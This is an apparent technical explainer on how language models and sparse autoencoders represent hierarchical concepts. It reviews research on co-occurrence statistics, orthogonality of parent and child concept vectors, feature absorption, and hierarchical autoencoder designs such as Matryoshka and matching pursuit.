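Words one step apart appear together about 1.8 times as often as they would by chance, words two steps apart 1.2 times, and words three steps apart 1.05 times. Individual pairs vary around these averages, but the theory doesn't account for that variation.

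### The organism tree

Each eigenvector of M defines an axis and assigns a number to every word. A word's coordinate along that axis is this number multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue, so the words are more spread out along axes with larger eigenvalues. If we keep all the axes and none of the eigenvalues is negative, the dot product of two words' vectors equals their entry in M.

Nava and Wyart's example has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, "flower" and "tree" below "plant", and "bird" and "fish" below "animal". Suppose we swap the whole plant branch with the whole animal branch. Every distance stays the same, so the matrix does too. We can therefore choose eigenvectors that either stay the same under this swap or change sign. The same applies to swapping "flower" with "tree", or "bird" with "fish". With the fitted curve, the first four eigenvectors are:

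| Axis | Eigenvalue | organism | plant | animal | flower, tree | bird, fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.28, 0.28 | 0.28, 0.28 |
| 2 | 2.71 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.39, 0.39 | −0.39, −0.39 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71, −0.71 | 0, 0 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 |

All the words have the same sign on the first axis. The second axis separates plants from animals, the third flower from tree, and the fourth bird from fish. The third and fourth axes have the same eigenvalue, so any rotation of them is equally valid, and real data may mix them. The fifth eigenvalue, 1.73, is close enough to theirs that noise could mix in that axis too.

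Nava and Wyart proved that this coarse-to-fine order holds for perfect binary trees of any depth, provided M is positive and falls with distance. A split near the top of the tree has more levels of words below it, all reinforcing the same contrast. In the proof, the matrix for a split with two levels below it contains the matrix for a split with one level below it as its upper-left corner, and the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is never smaller than that of such a corner. The proof extends to trees in which every node at a given level has the same number of children. WordNet is less regular, so the result can hold only approximately for real words.

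Counts with a different symmetry can produce a circle instead of a tree. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, used the same matrix for the months of the year. How often two months appear together depends mainly on the interval between them, so shifting every month by the same amount leaves the matrix almost unchanged. The eigenvectors are then sines and cosines, and the leading pair places the months on a circle. Trees and circles of concepts may therefore both come from how often words appear together in text.

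### Tests on real words

For their tests, Nava and Wyart chose 11,735 WordNet nouns that are single tokens for Gemma 2B and have one clearly preferred meaning. They computed word2vec-style vectors directly from the matrix and kept 2,048 dimensions, as in Gemma 2B. They then sampled binary trees of depth 3 from WordNet, each with 15 words, using up to 5,000 trees for each of the 21 words that could be at the top.

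For each tree, they compared the k leading eigenvectors of the theoretical matrix with those of the matrix of dot products between the real word vectors. They measured the overlap between the two k-dimensional subspaces instead of matching eigenvectors one by one, because eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues can be rotated into one another. The score is 1 if the subspaces coincide and averages k/15 if one is random, so chance is 0.27 for the first four eigenvectors.

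The word2vec vectors scored well above a baseline in which the researchers shuffled the vectors among all the words. The original vectors also beat a stricter baseline that shuffled only the 15 vectors within each tree, so the result depends on each word's position in the tree, not just on which words are in it. But this test is partly circular. The theoretical matrix is a smoothed version of the one that produced the vectors, so a high score mainly shows that the scatter around the average curve is small enough to ignore.

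Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors are a more independent test because they come from a trained language model, not the Wikipedia counts. They also aligned with the theory substantially better than the shuffled vectors did, whether or not Nava and Wyart whitened them. In the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the alignment was much weaker but still above both baselines. The input for that test was a single word or phrase, such as "Sea Turtle", which may have been too little context for those layers.

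### Near-orthogonality from counts alone

Park and colleagues' theory concerns concept vectors, which represent whole categories, rather than the vectors of single words such as "animal". In the small organism tree, the cosine between the vector for "animal" and the difference "bird" − "animal" is −0.60, whereas the theory requires zero. If we represent the animal concept by the mean of "animal", "bird" and "fish", the cosine is −0.04.

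That small value isn't evidence by itself, because the word lists are nested. Nava and Wyart therefore drew a separate sample of words for each concept, as Park and colleagues had done. They tested Gemma's unembedding vectors and artificial vectors computed only from the fitted curve. For both, the cosines between parents and child-specific parts clustered near zero. They weren't exactly zero even for the artificial vectors, which contain no noise.

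When the researchers assigned each child a random parent, the cosines moved far from zero, but this is a weak control. Shuffling the vectors among the words is a better control, and it also moved the cosines away from zero in a related test that compared successive steps down the hierarchy.

Word statistics can also explain why a concept vector has a high dot product with words in its category that weren't used to estimate it. Suppose we estimate the animal vector from just "animal" and "bird". Its dot product with "fish" is 0.37, because "fish" is one step from "animal" and two from "bird", while its dot product with "tree" is 0.03. A nonsense category doesn't show this difference, because its remaining words are no closer to the sampled ones than any other words are.

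Park and colleagues derived orthogonality from what a concept vector has to do, while Nava and Wyart get approximately the same pattern from a curve with two fitted numbers. Finding the pattern in a language model therefore doesn't establish whether the model has a special mechanism for hierarchy. Even if the model inherited the arrangement from text, it could still make use of it. The cosines varied more for the artificial vectors than for Gemma's, so the fitted curve doesn't fully reproduce the model's geometry.

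### How the statistics could shape a language model

Word2vec learns from pairs of nearby words, whereas a language model learns to predict the next token from everything before it. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) analyses a matrix suited to next-token prediction, which records which words ever follow which contexts. In the paper's simplified model of training, the word and context vectors come to approximately factor this matrix.

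Their toy data consisted of sentences pairing organisms with properties, such as "The organism that grows roots is the tulip". The largest factor separated plants from animals, and the second separated mammals from other animals. They also showed that a version of the model with a squared-error loss learns larger factors sooner, so broad distinctions should appear first. However, the analysis treats each context's vector as a free parameter, but a transformer has to compute it from the text. The analysis also assumes at least as many dimensions as words, and Gemma 2B has far fewer dimensions than words.

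In an earlier paper, *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) gave the training algorithm a larger role. They argued that next-token prediction and gradient descent together favour one direction per concept. In their simulations, the directions for different concepts were nearly orthogonal even when the concepts were statistically dependent. This effect could be another source of orthogonality, but their orthogonality theorem assumes that every combination of concepts can occur. A strict hierarchy breaks that assumption, because nothing can be a bird without being an animal.

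More direct evidence comes from changing the training text and observing the effect on a model. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented eight entities and arranged them in a binary tree, with shared properties at each branching point. They described the entities in sentences of made-up words and mixed these sentences into the data for further training of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo 2. The new sentences were about 2–4% of the training tokens.

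Before this training, clustering the activations for the eight names did not recover the tree. Afterwards, it recovered the whole tree in a middle layer of OLMo 2 1B and nearly all of it in Pythia 160M. The models also extended a new property of one entity to its sibling more readily than to entities in other branches. This preference disappeared when the researchers left out the shared properties. This is good evidence that text can create a hierarchy in a model's activations, although clustering doesn't measure whether the child-specific parts are orthogonal to their parents.

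The researchers shuffled the sentences, so siblings should have been no closer together in the text than other entities. Siblings instead shared the words that appeared with them. Karkada and colleagues found something similar when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. With a moderate number of dimensions, the months still formed a circle, because many other words also vary with the time of year. A family can therefore keep its geometry even if its members never appear together, provided they appear with enough of the same words.

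### A linear map from child to parent

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Masaki Sakata and colleagues looked for hierarchy in the middle layers of four models, using names from five domains: locations, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. The names could be several tokens long.

They approximated the model's own computation between two layers by a linear map. For Llama 3.1 8B, the input s was the activation vector at the last token of the child's name in layer 12, and the output o was the average vector over the parent's tokens in layer 21:

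o ≈ Ws + b

To find W and b, they measured how small changes in s affected o and averaged the results over eight examples. They then applied an approximate inverse of the map to the parent's vector, which gave a direction in layer 12 for "has this parent". They fitted a separate map for each domain and each level of the hierarchy.

The first test was to identify a child's parent by choosing the direction with the largest dot product. The second was to steer the model, for example by subtracting the direction for "part of France" from the activations for "Paris" and adding the one for "part of Germany". Steering succeeded if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France. The researchers fitted the location maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa, to avoid testing on branches used for fitting.

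| Model | Parent identified | With shuffled parent labels | Steering success | With random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.84 | 0.018 | 0.57 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.007 | 0.56 | 0.001 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.007 | 0.47 | 0.001 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.016 | 0.35 | 0.014 |

The shuffled-label control rules out maps that only distinguish one level of the hierarchy from the next. The random-direction control shows that a push of the same size isn't enough to change the answer. Averaging the children's activations worked much less well than the map, identifying 40% of parents and steering successfully in 16% of cases on Llama 3.1 8B. All these figures cover only relations that the model already answered correctly in a multiple-choice test.

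A direction that identifies the parent doesn't always control the answer. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the method identified 76% of parents but steered successfully in only 12% of cases. Steering success also depends on which layers are changed. Sakata and colleagues normally changed the activations in every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, success fell from 0.56 to 0.40 when they changed only layers 1–10, and to 0.04 when they changed only layers 12–21. By the middle layers, the model may already have passed the relevant information on to other tokens.

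### Separate subspaces with a similar layout

Both tests on Llama 3.1 8B worked best when the inverse map used about 150 to 250 of the model's 4,096 dimensions. These dimensions differed between domains. A map fitted on one domain often identified parents in another reasonably well, but steering with it succeeded much less often, and almost never for some pairs of domains. Using one map for all five domains lowered steering success from 0.56 to 0.36.

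Sakata and colleagues also compared the shapes of the domains with a method that tracks the clusters and loops that form as balls around the points grow. The average distance between two domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a domain and a baseline of random vectors or nouns from ordinary text. They conclude that the domains occupy different subspaces but have a similar internal layout. However, some of the difference may come from processing, because the domains' vectors had gone through the inverse map, averaging and scaling, while the nouns' vectors came straight from the model's activations.

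Another experiment comes closer to Park and colleagues' theory. If the vector for Japan contains the vectors for Eastern Asia and Asia, then replacing it with the vector for France should also change the region and the continent, while replacing it with the vector for China should change neither. In one successful case, the researchers changed the country of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, and the model's answers for the region and continent changed to Northern Africa and Africa.

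Across locations in Llama 3.1 8B, edits that should have changed all three levels changed the country in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. Since the continent changed more often than the country, the effect can't simply have passed upwards. When the region or continent should have stayed the same, it did so in 85% of cases, but this is less impressive because a weak edit also preserves the old answers. Averaging the children's activations preserved slightly more of these answers but changed far fewer of those that should have changed.

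None of these experiments tests hierarchical orthogonality. The researchers scaled every direction to length 1, but the theory's definition of the child-specific part depends on the lengths of the parent and child vectors. Gangloff's inner-layer study did test for hierarchical orthogonality in mathematical structures and didn't find it.

Other concepts in the middle layers clearly aren't orthogonal. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built 32 axes from pairs of opposites such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. In Llama 3.2 3B, the first three principal components explained more than 45% of the variance among the axes, compared with 9% for orthogonal axes of equal length. The cosines between axes followed the correlations in people's ratings, and they predicted how far steering a word along one axis would shift the model's judgement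 on another. People tend to associate beauty with softness, so these results don't contradict a theory that requires orthogonality only for concepts that vary independently. Kozlowski and Boutyline also computed the cosines without whitening.

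## Comparing the theory with split families

Child latents that lie close to their parent are consistent with the theory. If a child concept's vector is its parent's vector plus an orthogonal component, the child has a positive cosine with the parent, so children cluster around the parent. The same activations can be built from either orthogonal latents that fire together or clustered latents that fire alone. To test the theory on a dictionary, we therefore need the lengths of the concept vectors as well as their directions. No published study seems to do this for decoder directions, though a study of nested concepts in Gemma 2 2B gives some indirect evidence.

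### Two dictionaries for the same activations

The apparent conflict comes partly from a common summary of the theory, that concepts on different levels of a hierarchy are orthogonal. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) defines conditional orthogonality this way and describes the definition as a paraphrase of Park and colleagues. In Park and colleagues' theorem, however, only the child-specific part is orthogonal to the parent. Let a be the vector for "animal" and s₁ the part specific to dogs, so the dog vector is a + s₁. A dictionary with latents for a and s₁ and one with latents for a and a + s₁ both agree with the theorem, but only the first is conditionally orthogonal.

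Suppose the activation is a on tokens about animals in general, a + s₁ on dog tokens and a + s₂ on cat tokens, where a, s₁ and s₂ are orthogonal unit vectors. A "parts" dictionary has latents for a, s₁ and s₂. A "whole-child" dictionary has latents for a, a + s₁ and a + s₂. Both have three latents and reconstruct every activation perfectly.

| | Parts dictionary | Whole-child dictionary |
|---|---|---|
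| Parent–child decoder cosine | 0 | 0.71 |
| Sibling decoder cosine | 0 | 0.50 |
| Latents active on a general animal token | 1 | 1 |
| Latents active on a dog token | 2 | 1 |
| Total activation on a dog token | 2 | 1.41 |
| Dog tokens on which the animal latent fires | All | None |
| Tokens on which the dog and cat latents both fire | None | None |

Absorption leads from the first dictionary to the second because the second uses fewer latents on each child token. The siblings never fire together in either dictionary, since no token here is about both a dog and a cat. Rare co-firing between siblings is therefore evidence about the concepts, not about which dictionary the autoencoder has learned. A better way to distinguish the dictionaries is to check whether the parent fires on its children's tokens.

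Even that clue doesn't determine the angle. Peng and colleagues point out that we can take any multiple of the parent's direction out of the child's and make up for it by having the parent fire more strongly:

z₀a + z₁s₁ = (z₀ + λz₁)a + z₁(s₁ − λa)

Here z₀ and z₁ are the two activations and λ is zero or positive. Each latent still fires on the same tokens as before. With λ = 1, the child's direction has a cosine of −0.71 with its parent's. A negative λ gives partial absorption, and the firing pattern stays the same until the parent's activation on the child's tokens reaches zero. The cosine can therefore take any value from just above −1 to just below 0.71 with the same firing pattern, the same L0 and perfect reconstruction.

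An L1 penalty favors the top of that range, but a TopK autoencoder minimizes only squared error, which doesn't favor any part of it. If a parent and child fire together and their directions are orthogonal, the angle may just be where training stopped. This is why Peng and colleagues' theorem for hierarchies doesn't cover directions. It guarantees only that a wide enough dictionary with the right sparsity recovers when the parent and each child are active.

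### Which one an autoencoder learns

Training can produce either dictionary from the same data. In a toy hierarchy from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an ordinary autoencoder learned child latents similar to their parent, and the parent didn't fire when its children did. A Matryoshka autoencoder learned nearly the true vectors, with only small overlaps between them, and its parent latent still fired when its children did.

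Peng and colleagues' a-prefix family shows both forms in real embedding models. At width 2,048, the latent closest to the "a" direction did not fire on most of the examples for "ab", "ap" and "as", each of which had its own whole-child latent. At width 131,072, the "a" latent fired on 93% to 98% of these examples. The largest autoencoder also had a higher L0. When the researchers let the smaller autoencoders use as many active latents as the largest one, the drop in how well any single latent detected "a" disappeared, so tight sparsity may explain this split better than width does.

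The theory explains the sequence by the number of latents available for a parent with two children. With one latent, the autoencoder's best choice is a mixture dominated by the parent. With two, it should learn the two whole children. It needs three to represent the parent and the child-specific parts separately.

Sparsity had a similar effect on firing in Gemma 2 2B. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* examined TopK autoencoders with about 65,000 latents on the first-letter task. When a child latent fired, the parent latent for its letter also fired 41% of the time at an L0 of 40, 91% at 160 and 99% at 640. But at 640 the main parent latent fired on at least half the tokens for each of about nine letters, so it was hardly specific to one letter. Raising L0 therefore did not produce a clean parts dictionary. Under Peng and colleagues' identity,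 the cosines need not have fallen as L0 rose, so they would have to be measured separately.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, a later paper co-written by two of the researchers who developed the theory, uses the parts form for autoencoders. It represents "corgi" as the sum of a "dog" vector and a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

### Why unit-length directions can't pass the test

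Park and colleagues tested their theory by subtracting the parent's vector from the child's and measuring the cosine between the result and the parent. It's tempting to do the same with decoder directions, but these usually have length 1. If the parent p and child c are unit vectors separated by an angle t, then

(c − p)·p = cos(t) − 1 = −2 sin²(t/2)

‖c − p‖ = 2 sin(t/2)

Dividing the first by the second gives a cosine of −sin(t/2), which is zero only if the two directions coincide.

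| Parent–child cosine | Example | Cosine between (child − parent) and parent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Near-duplicates | −0.07 |
| 0.71 | Whole-child dictionary above | −0.38 |
| 0.35 | a-prefix family at width 2,048 | −0.57 |
| 0 | Parts dictionary, or unrelated latents | −0.71 |

Even a perfect whole-child dictionary fails the test, and the latent pairs that come closest to passing are duplicates. The parts dictionary scores the same as a pair of unrelated latents. Its child latent is already the difference between child and parent, so the test subtracts the parent a second time.

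Letting the child's length vary makes the test too easy. If we multiply c by r, the dot product becomes r cos(t) − 1, which is zero when r = 1/cos(t). Any latent with a positive cosine to the parent then passes, including about half of all unrelated latents. A pair with a cosine of 0.02 passes if we make the child 50 times as long. Projecting the parent out of the child also makes the test too easy, because the remainder is always orthogonal to the parent.

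Without the child's length, its angle with the parent can't show whether the child-specific part is orthogonal to the parent. Suppose a parent of length 1 has a child-specific part of length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.3. The child's cosine with the parent is then 0.81, the same as if the child-specific part were orthogonal and had length 0.73. Only the orthogonal case satisfies the theory, but both children have the same unit-length decoder direction.

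### Taking the lengths from the activations

Scaling a decoder direction to length 1 moves its length into the activations. In their definitions, Suvorikova and colleagues rescale the latent's activations by the inverse factor whenever they rescale a decoder vector, so the reconstruction doesn't change. The natural way to recover the length is to multiply each direction by the latent's typical activation.

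Let h_p be the parent's average activation on tokens where the parent concept is present but no child latent fires, and h_c the child's average activation on its own tokens. The vectors to compare are h_p p and h_c c, and the theory requires

h_c cos(t) / h_p = 1

This ratio is the amount of the parent's direction that the child latent supplies, divided by the amount the parent latent supplies elsewhere. In the whole-child dictionary, the child fires at 1.41 and has a cosine of 0.71 with a parent that fires at 1, so the ratio is 1. For the oblique child in the last example, it is 1.61 × 0.81 = 1.3.

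The ratio is also safer than the cosine of the difference. An unrelated latent, orthogonal to the parent, gives a cosine of −0.71 if it fires as strongly as the parent, which is clearly a failure. If it fires five times as strongly, the cosine is −1/√26, or about −0.20, which could be mistaken for a slightly noisy success. The ratio is zero in both cases.

The "short" latent from the absorption experiments roughly passes, because it supplied about as much of the letter's direction as the main "starts with S" latent did on other words. But if we treat the letter's probe direction as the parent and use unit lengths, the "short" latent scores −0.66, almost as bad as an unrelated latent.

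When absorption is partial, we have to add what the parent itself contributes. If h_p′ is the parent's average activation on the child's tokens, the condition becomes

h_c cos(t) + h_p′ = h_p

The sum is 0 + 1 = 1 in the parts dictionary, and it is also 1 in every dictionary in between, because Peng and colleagues' identity leaves it unchanged.

However, other latents can interfere with the sum. In one TopK autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, *A Geometric View* found a latent for the letters "st" that fired in place of the main S latent on tokens such as "stasis". In eight examples, this latent supplied between 1.14 and 2.05 times as much of the letter's direction as the activation contained. Something else in the reconstruction had to remove the surplus, or it remained as error. Projecting the model's activations onto the parent's direction may be more reliable than using the individual latents.

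### Children should project equally onto their parent

The second of Park and colleagues' results gives a prediction that doesn't need the parent's length. If m and b are the vectors for two children of a, then a·(m − b) = 0, so

a·m = a·b

Every child has the same projection onto the parent. For two whole-child latents, this means

h₁ cos(t₁) = h₂ cos(t₂)

If one sibling has a cosine of 0.8 with the parent and another has 0.4, the second should typically fire twice as strongly. Siblings lie at equal angles to the parent, as on a cone, only if their child-specific parts have equal lengths.

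The parent coefficients of the three children in the a-prefix family were within about 6% of one another. These coefficients would match the prediction if the three children typically fire at similar strengths.

In a parts dictionary, the child latents all have zero projection, so they pass the test trivially. We should instead compare how strongly the parent activates on each child's tokens. For example, the "animal" latent should fire about as strongly on dog tokens as on cat tokens. This comparison could also expose false parents, such as the time latent in *Tree SAE*, which fired only weakly on the tokens of its political child.

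Unequal projections wouldn't be enough to reject the theory. In the theory, a word either names an animal or doesn't. But in a middle layer, "animal" could be stronger when it matters more to the text, and how much it matters may differ between texts about dogs and texts about parasites. A fair test would compare the differences between siblings with the variation within each sibling's tokens.

### Other mismatches

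The theory's orthogonality holds in the whitened space, but most autoencoders work on raw activations from a middle layer. An invertible linear map keeps a child equal to the sum of its parent and a child-specific part, but may not keep those two vectors orthogonal. The sum can therefore carry over to raw activations even where the orthogonality doesn't.

At the last layer we could convert between the two systems, but it's easy to do it backwards. We add decoder directions to activations, so they behave like context vectors and must be multiplied by Cov(γ)^(1/2), the inverse of the matrix that whitens the unembedding vectors.

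There is no equivalent method for a middle layer. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two orthogonal decoder directions can have exactly the same first-order effect on the model's output, so the angle between two directions in a middle layer needn't match the angle at the last layer. One option is to estimate how the later layers transform a small change in the activation, apply that transformation to both decoder directions, and compare the results at the last layer. The transformation varies from token to token, so the result would depend on which texts we averaged over.

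The theory also defines concepts by their effect on the next token, while a latent's label usually describes the text it fires on. In the theory, the "animal" vector makes the next token more likely to be an animal word, but a latent that fires on "dog" may promote "barked". Park and colleagues used lists of the words that belong to each concept, but no one has a complete list of the texts that belong to a latent's concept.

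Finally, the test needs a suitable baseline. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) drew pairs of random low-dimensional subspaces in about 4,000 dimensions and found that the average angle between their best-aligned directions was 88.7°. The child-specific parts of a family also span a low-dimensional subspace, so an angle of 88° to another family or to the parent would mean little. The baseline should use latents from other families that fire about as often and as strongly as the real children. Zhang and colleagues replaced children with children from other families and kept the family size the same, but say that a stricter control should also match word frequency, decoder length, depth in the hierarchy and similarity of spelling.

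### Nested human concepts in Gemma 2 2B

*A Geometric View*, first posted in June 2026, has the most extensive data on whether autoencoders preserve human hierarchies. It covers 36 autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with ReLU and TopK designs, three widths and six sparsity levels. The study defined 1,628 concepts on 168,964 input tokens made of English letters. Most of the concepts were spelling patterns, such as "starts with s" and "starts with st", and 16 were word lists, such as weekdays and months.

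For each concept, the researchers considered the latents that fired on at least 70% of the concept's tokens and chose the one that fired on the fewest tokens overall. They then took pairs in which a parent concept contains a child concept, as "starts with s" contains "starts with st". They counted the child's latent as inside the parent's if the parent's latent also fired on at least 70% of the tokens that the child's latent fired on.

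| Outcome for 58,104 nested pairs | Share |
|---|---|
| Child's latent inside the parent's | 0.8% |
| Both concepts have the same latent ("merged") | 39% |
| Neither latent inside the other ("not nested") | 29% |
| No suitable latent for the parent concept | 30% |
| Parent's latent inside the child's | 0.4% |

Merging is easy to explain, since a dictionary may have no latent for "starts with wa", and in that case the smallest latent that covers it is the one for "w". It is more surprising that 27% of two-letter prefixes weren't nested in their letter. The rate for random subsets of the same size was 1.4%, so the method itself doesn't produce many of these failures.

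The main cause was a difference between the human concept and the concept the latent represented. The latent for a letter usually responded to that letter anywhere near the start of a word, so the latents for "t" and "w" both covered tokens that start with "tw". In one autoencoder the "w" latent was smaller, so it became the latent for "tw", and only 6% of the tokens that activated it also activated the "t" latent. In effect "tw" has two parents, as in the grids of tokens and contexts.

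Word lists such as weekdays often had their own latents, but in 60% of cases these lay outside the latent for the broader group, such as time, compared with 13% for random subsets. The word lists were properly nested in only 12% of cases.

The share of pairs that weren't nested rose from 12% to 63% as the child concepts got smaller and L0 got larger. The researchers also tested whether geometry could predict which pairs would fail to nest and which would merge. They scored each prediction by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen non-nested pair ranks above a randomly chosen merged pair. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation, and values near 0 or 1 mean strong separation.

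Children that weren't nested pointed somewhat further away from their parent's direction than nested children did. When one of each was compared, the non-nested child was less aligned with its parent 71% of the time (AUC 0.29), which fell to 62% after controlling for size. A child's position along the parent's direction didn't usefully predict whether it was nested (AUC 0.52).

This pair of results is roughly what equal projection would produce, although the researchers conclude that geometry explains little. If all children have the same projection onto their parent, they can differ only in their child-specific parts. A child with a longer child-specific part points further away from the parent and leaves more for a separate latent to represent, so it is less likely to merge. The support for the theory is weak, because two groups can have similar rankings without having equal projections,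 and the theory's prediction is about whitened vectors.

The nesting results are consistent with the theory, because a whole-child dictionary can represent an orthogonal hierarchy perfectly even though no child latent lies inside its parent latent. But this kind of absorption can't explain most of the failures, since the parent latent missed most of the child in only 1.5% to 22% of the pairs.

Tests on real latents face a more serious difficulty because many apparent children aren't subsets of their parents. The study found 7,067 latents that carried a letter's direction on tokens where the letter's main latents didn't fire. About half of the tokens these latents fired on didn't start with that letter. The "st" latent also fires on "estanding", and other latents respond to a word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "zuhause". The theorem doesn't apply to such pairs, so including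 them in an orthogonality test would mix them with real failures of the theory.

Starting from the latents instead of from human concepts gave better pairs. For each latent, the researchers found its parent, the smallest other latent that contained it. When the parent fired on less than 1% of tokens, 70% of pairs were genuine cases of general and specific. For example, latents for Reuters and CNN lay inside one for news media. When the parent fired on more than 10% of tokens, only 3% of pairs were genuine, and 87% of child latents had a parent this broad. The pairs with parents below 1% would be a sensible sample for an orthogonality test. So would the 114,762 parent–child pairs that Peng and colleagues extracted from their largest dictionary, which include a chain from "food" to "potatoes" to "hash browns".

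### The closest measurements on decoder directions

Two existing sets of measurements come close to testing the theory. *Tree SAE* reports that the decoder directions of parent-child pairs with perfect coverage were nearly orthogonal on average. A parts dictionary would produce this result, but so would pairs of unrelated features, and some of the measured pairs had false parents.

In their Pythia-160m experiments, Zhang and colleagues used WordNet families and, as in the theory, treated each child as the parent plus an orthogonal part. But they did not subtract the parent from the child. The missing test would be convenient to run on their 75 held-out families at layer 6.

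They also added directions to the model's activations at that layer and measured how much the output shifted towards the parent category. The median shift was 0.0523 for both the parent's and the child's directions, and close to zero for random directions. Reversing the parent's direction gave −0.0474. A child direction therefore carries its parent's effect. But if it had a cosine of 0.71 with the parent and only the shared part mattered, we would expect a shift of about 0.037. The child-specific part may also promote the parent category, or the two directions may often have been nearly the same. Zhang and colleagues propose distinguishing these possibilities by repeating the experiment with the parent's direction removed from the child's.

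## Autoencoders trained to represent a hierarchy

Several newer autoencoders are designed to form split families during training, so researchers don't have to search for them afterwards. Four of the five designs below reduced absorption compared with ordinary autoencoders. But each design also pushes features toward a particular arrangement of directions and firing patterns, and some of those patterns would appear no matter what the language model's concepts were like.

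### Nested prefixes

A Matryoshka autoencoder has to reconstruct an activation from each of several nested lists of latents. The training loss adds up the squared errors ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² for several values of m, where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. The shortest list has few latents to cover every input, which favors broad concepts. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* used lists of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents.

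Training with nested lists discourages absorption. In the earlier example, the activation is a on general animal tokens and a + s₁ on dog tokens. Suppose the first list contains the animal latent but not the dog latent. If the animal latent doesn't fire on a dog token, as in absorption, the first list reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. If it fires at 1, the error is 1. With an L1 penalty of λ on each list (and ignoring how the penalty shrinks activations), the combined loss for the first list and the full list is 2 + 1.41λ with absorption and 1 + 3λ without it. Absorption gives the lower loss only when λ is above about 0.63, whereas in an ordinary autoencoder it does so for any positive λ.

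This protection works only if one of the lists includes the parent but not the child. The last 34,816 latents of the Gemma autoencoder are all added to the lists together, so one of them can still absorb another. Varying the list lengths at random during training would separate any pair some of the time, but fixed lengths scored slightly better.

At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK autoencoder. It needed one latent per letter on average, and the BatchTopK autoencoder needed three. The Matryoshka autoencoder explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

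The average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and that of its nearest neighbor was also lower. We would expect this if children no longer contained their parent's direction, but the average covers every latent, so it doesn't measure the parent–child angle specifically.

Preventing absorption can distort the siblings instead. When *From Flat to Hierarchical* tested Matryoshka autoencoders on an artificial hierarchy with orthogonal concepts, the runs that avoided absorption had siblings with negative cosines. A small calculation suggests why. Suppose a parent has n children that never occur together, each present on a share q of the parent's tokens. In the first list, the parent latent has to stand in for all of them, so its best direction includes a little of each child-specific part:

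p = a + ε(s₁ + … + sₙ)

If the first list and the full list count equally and the parent always fires at 1, the best value is ε = q/(2 − nq). Each child latent then has to supply

sᵢ − ε(s₁ + … + sₙ)

which contains a negative amount of every sibling. With three children and q = 0.2, as in the artificial hierarchy, ε is 0.14 and the siblings have a cosine of −0.29. The real training used more lists, so the exact figure would differ. A negative sibling cosine in a Matryoshka dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the siblings as opposites.

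### Matching pursuit

*From Flat to Hierarchical* instead bases its approach on conditional orthogonality. Latents on different levels of the hierarchy should be orthogonal, as in a parts dictionary, but latents on the same level can be at any angle to each other.

To favor such dictionaries, the paper replaces the usual encoder with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks latents one at a time. It starts with the residual r = x − b, where b is the autoencoder's constant offset. At each step it finds the latent whose decoder direction has the largest dot product with r, uses that dot product as the latent's activation z, and subtracts zd from r. Because d has length 1, the new residual is orthogonal to it:

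d·(r − zd) = z − z = 0

Each step also lowers the squared error by z², so we can add latents after training without making the reconstruction worse. The residual needn't stay orthogonal to latents chosen in earlier steps, although in practice it nearly did.

Orthogonal residuals don't require orthogonal latents, however. On a dog token with activation a + s₁, a whole-child latent with direction (a + s₁)/√2 scores 1.41, while the animal latent scores 1. Matching pursuit picks the child latent first, which leaves no residual, so the animal latent doesn't fire. With a whole-child dictionary, matching pursuit automatically keeps the parent latent from firing on the child's tokens, whereas an ordinary autoencoder has to learn an encoder that does this.

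The artificial hierarchy had 20 concepts in 20 dimensions. Eleven were parents, and three of those had three children each. The researchers varied the cosine similarity between concepts on the same level from 0 to 0.9. At 0 and 0.3, matching pursuit recovered every concept and its activations. Ordinary and BatchTopK autoencoders absorbed parents into their children, and Matryoshka autoencoders avoided this only in some runs. At 0.6, matching pursuit only partly recovered the similarities. At 0.9, it kept the levels separate but lost most of the similarity between siblings.

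Two other differences may have helped matching pursuit. It used the same directions for encoding and decoding, and autoencoders tied in this way had avoided absorption in earlier toy experiments. It also kept adding latents until the residual was nearly zero or the set of active latents stopped changing, whereas the researchers trained the other designs to match the true average of 1.36 active latents. Without a sparsity target, absorption offered matching pursuit little advantage. The data also favored a parts dictionary, because the strengths of parents and children varied independently and a single latent for the whole child can't match both.

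In vision models and a small language model, matching pursuit produced dictionaries with more overlap between directions than ordinary autoencoders did, but the latents it used together on one input overlapped less. This resembles a split family whose siblings share a direction and fire separately. However, the encoder would tend to produce that pattern in any data, because after it subtracts one latent's contribution, a second latent with a similar direction usually has little left to explain.

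### The disagreement over matching pursuit

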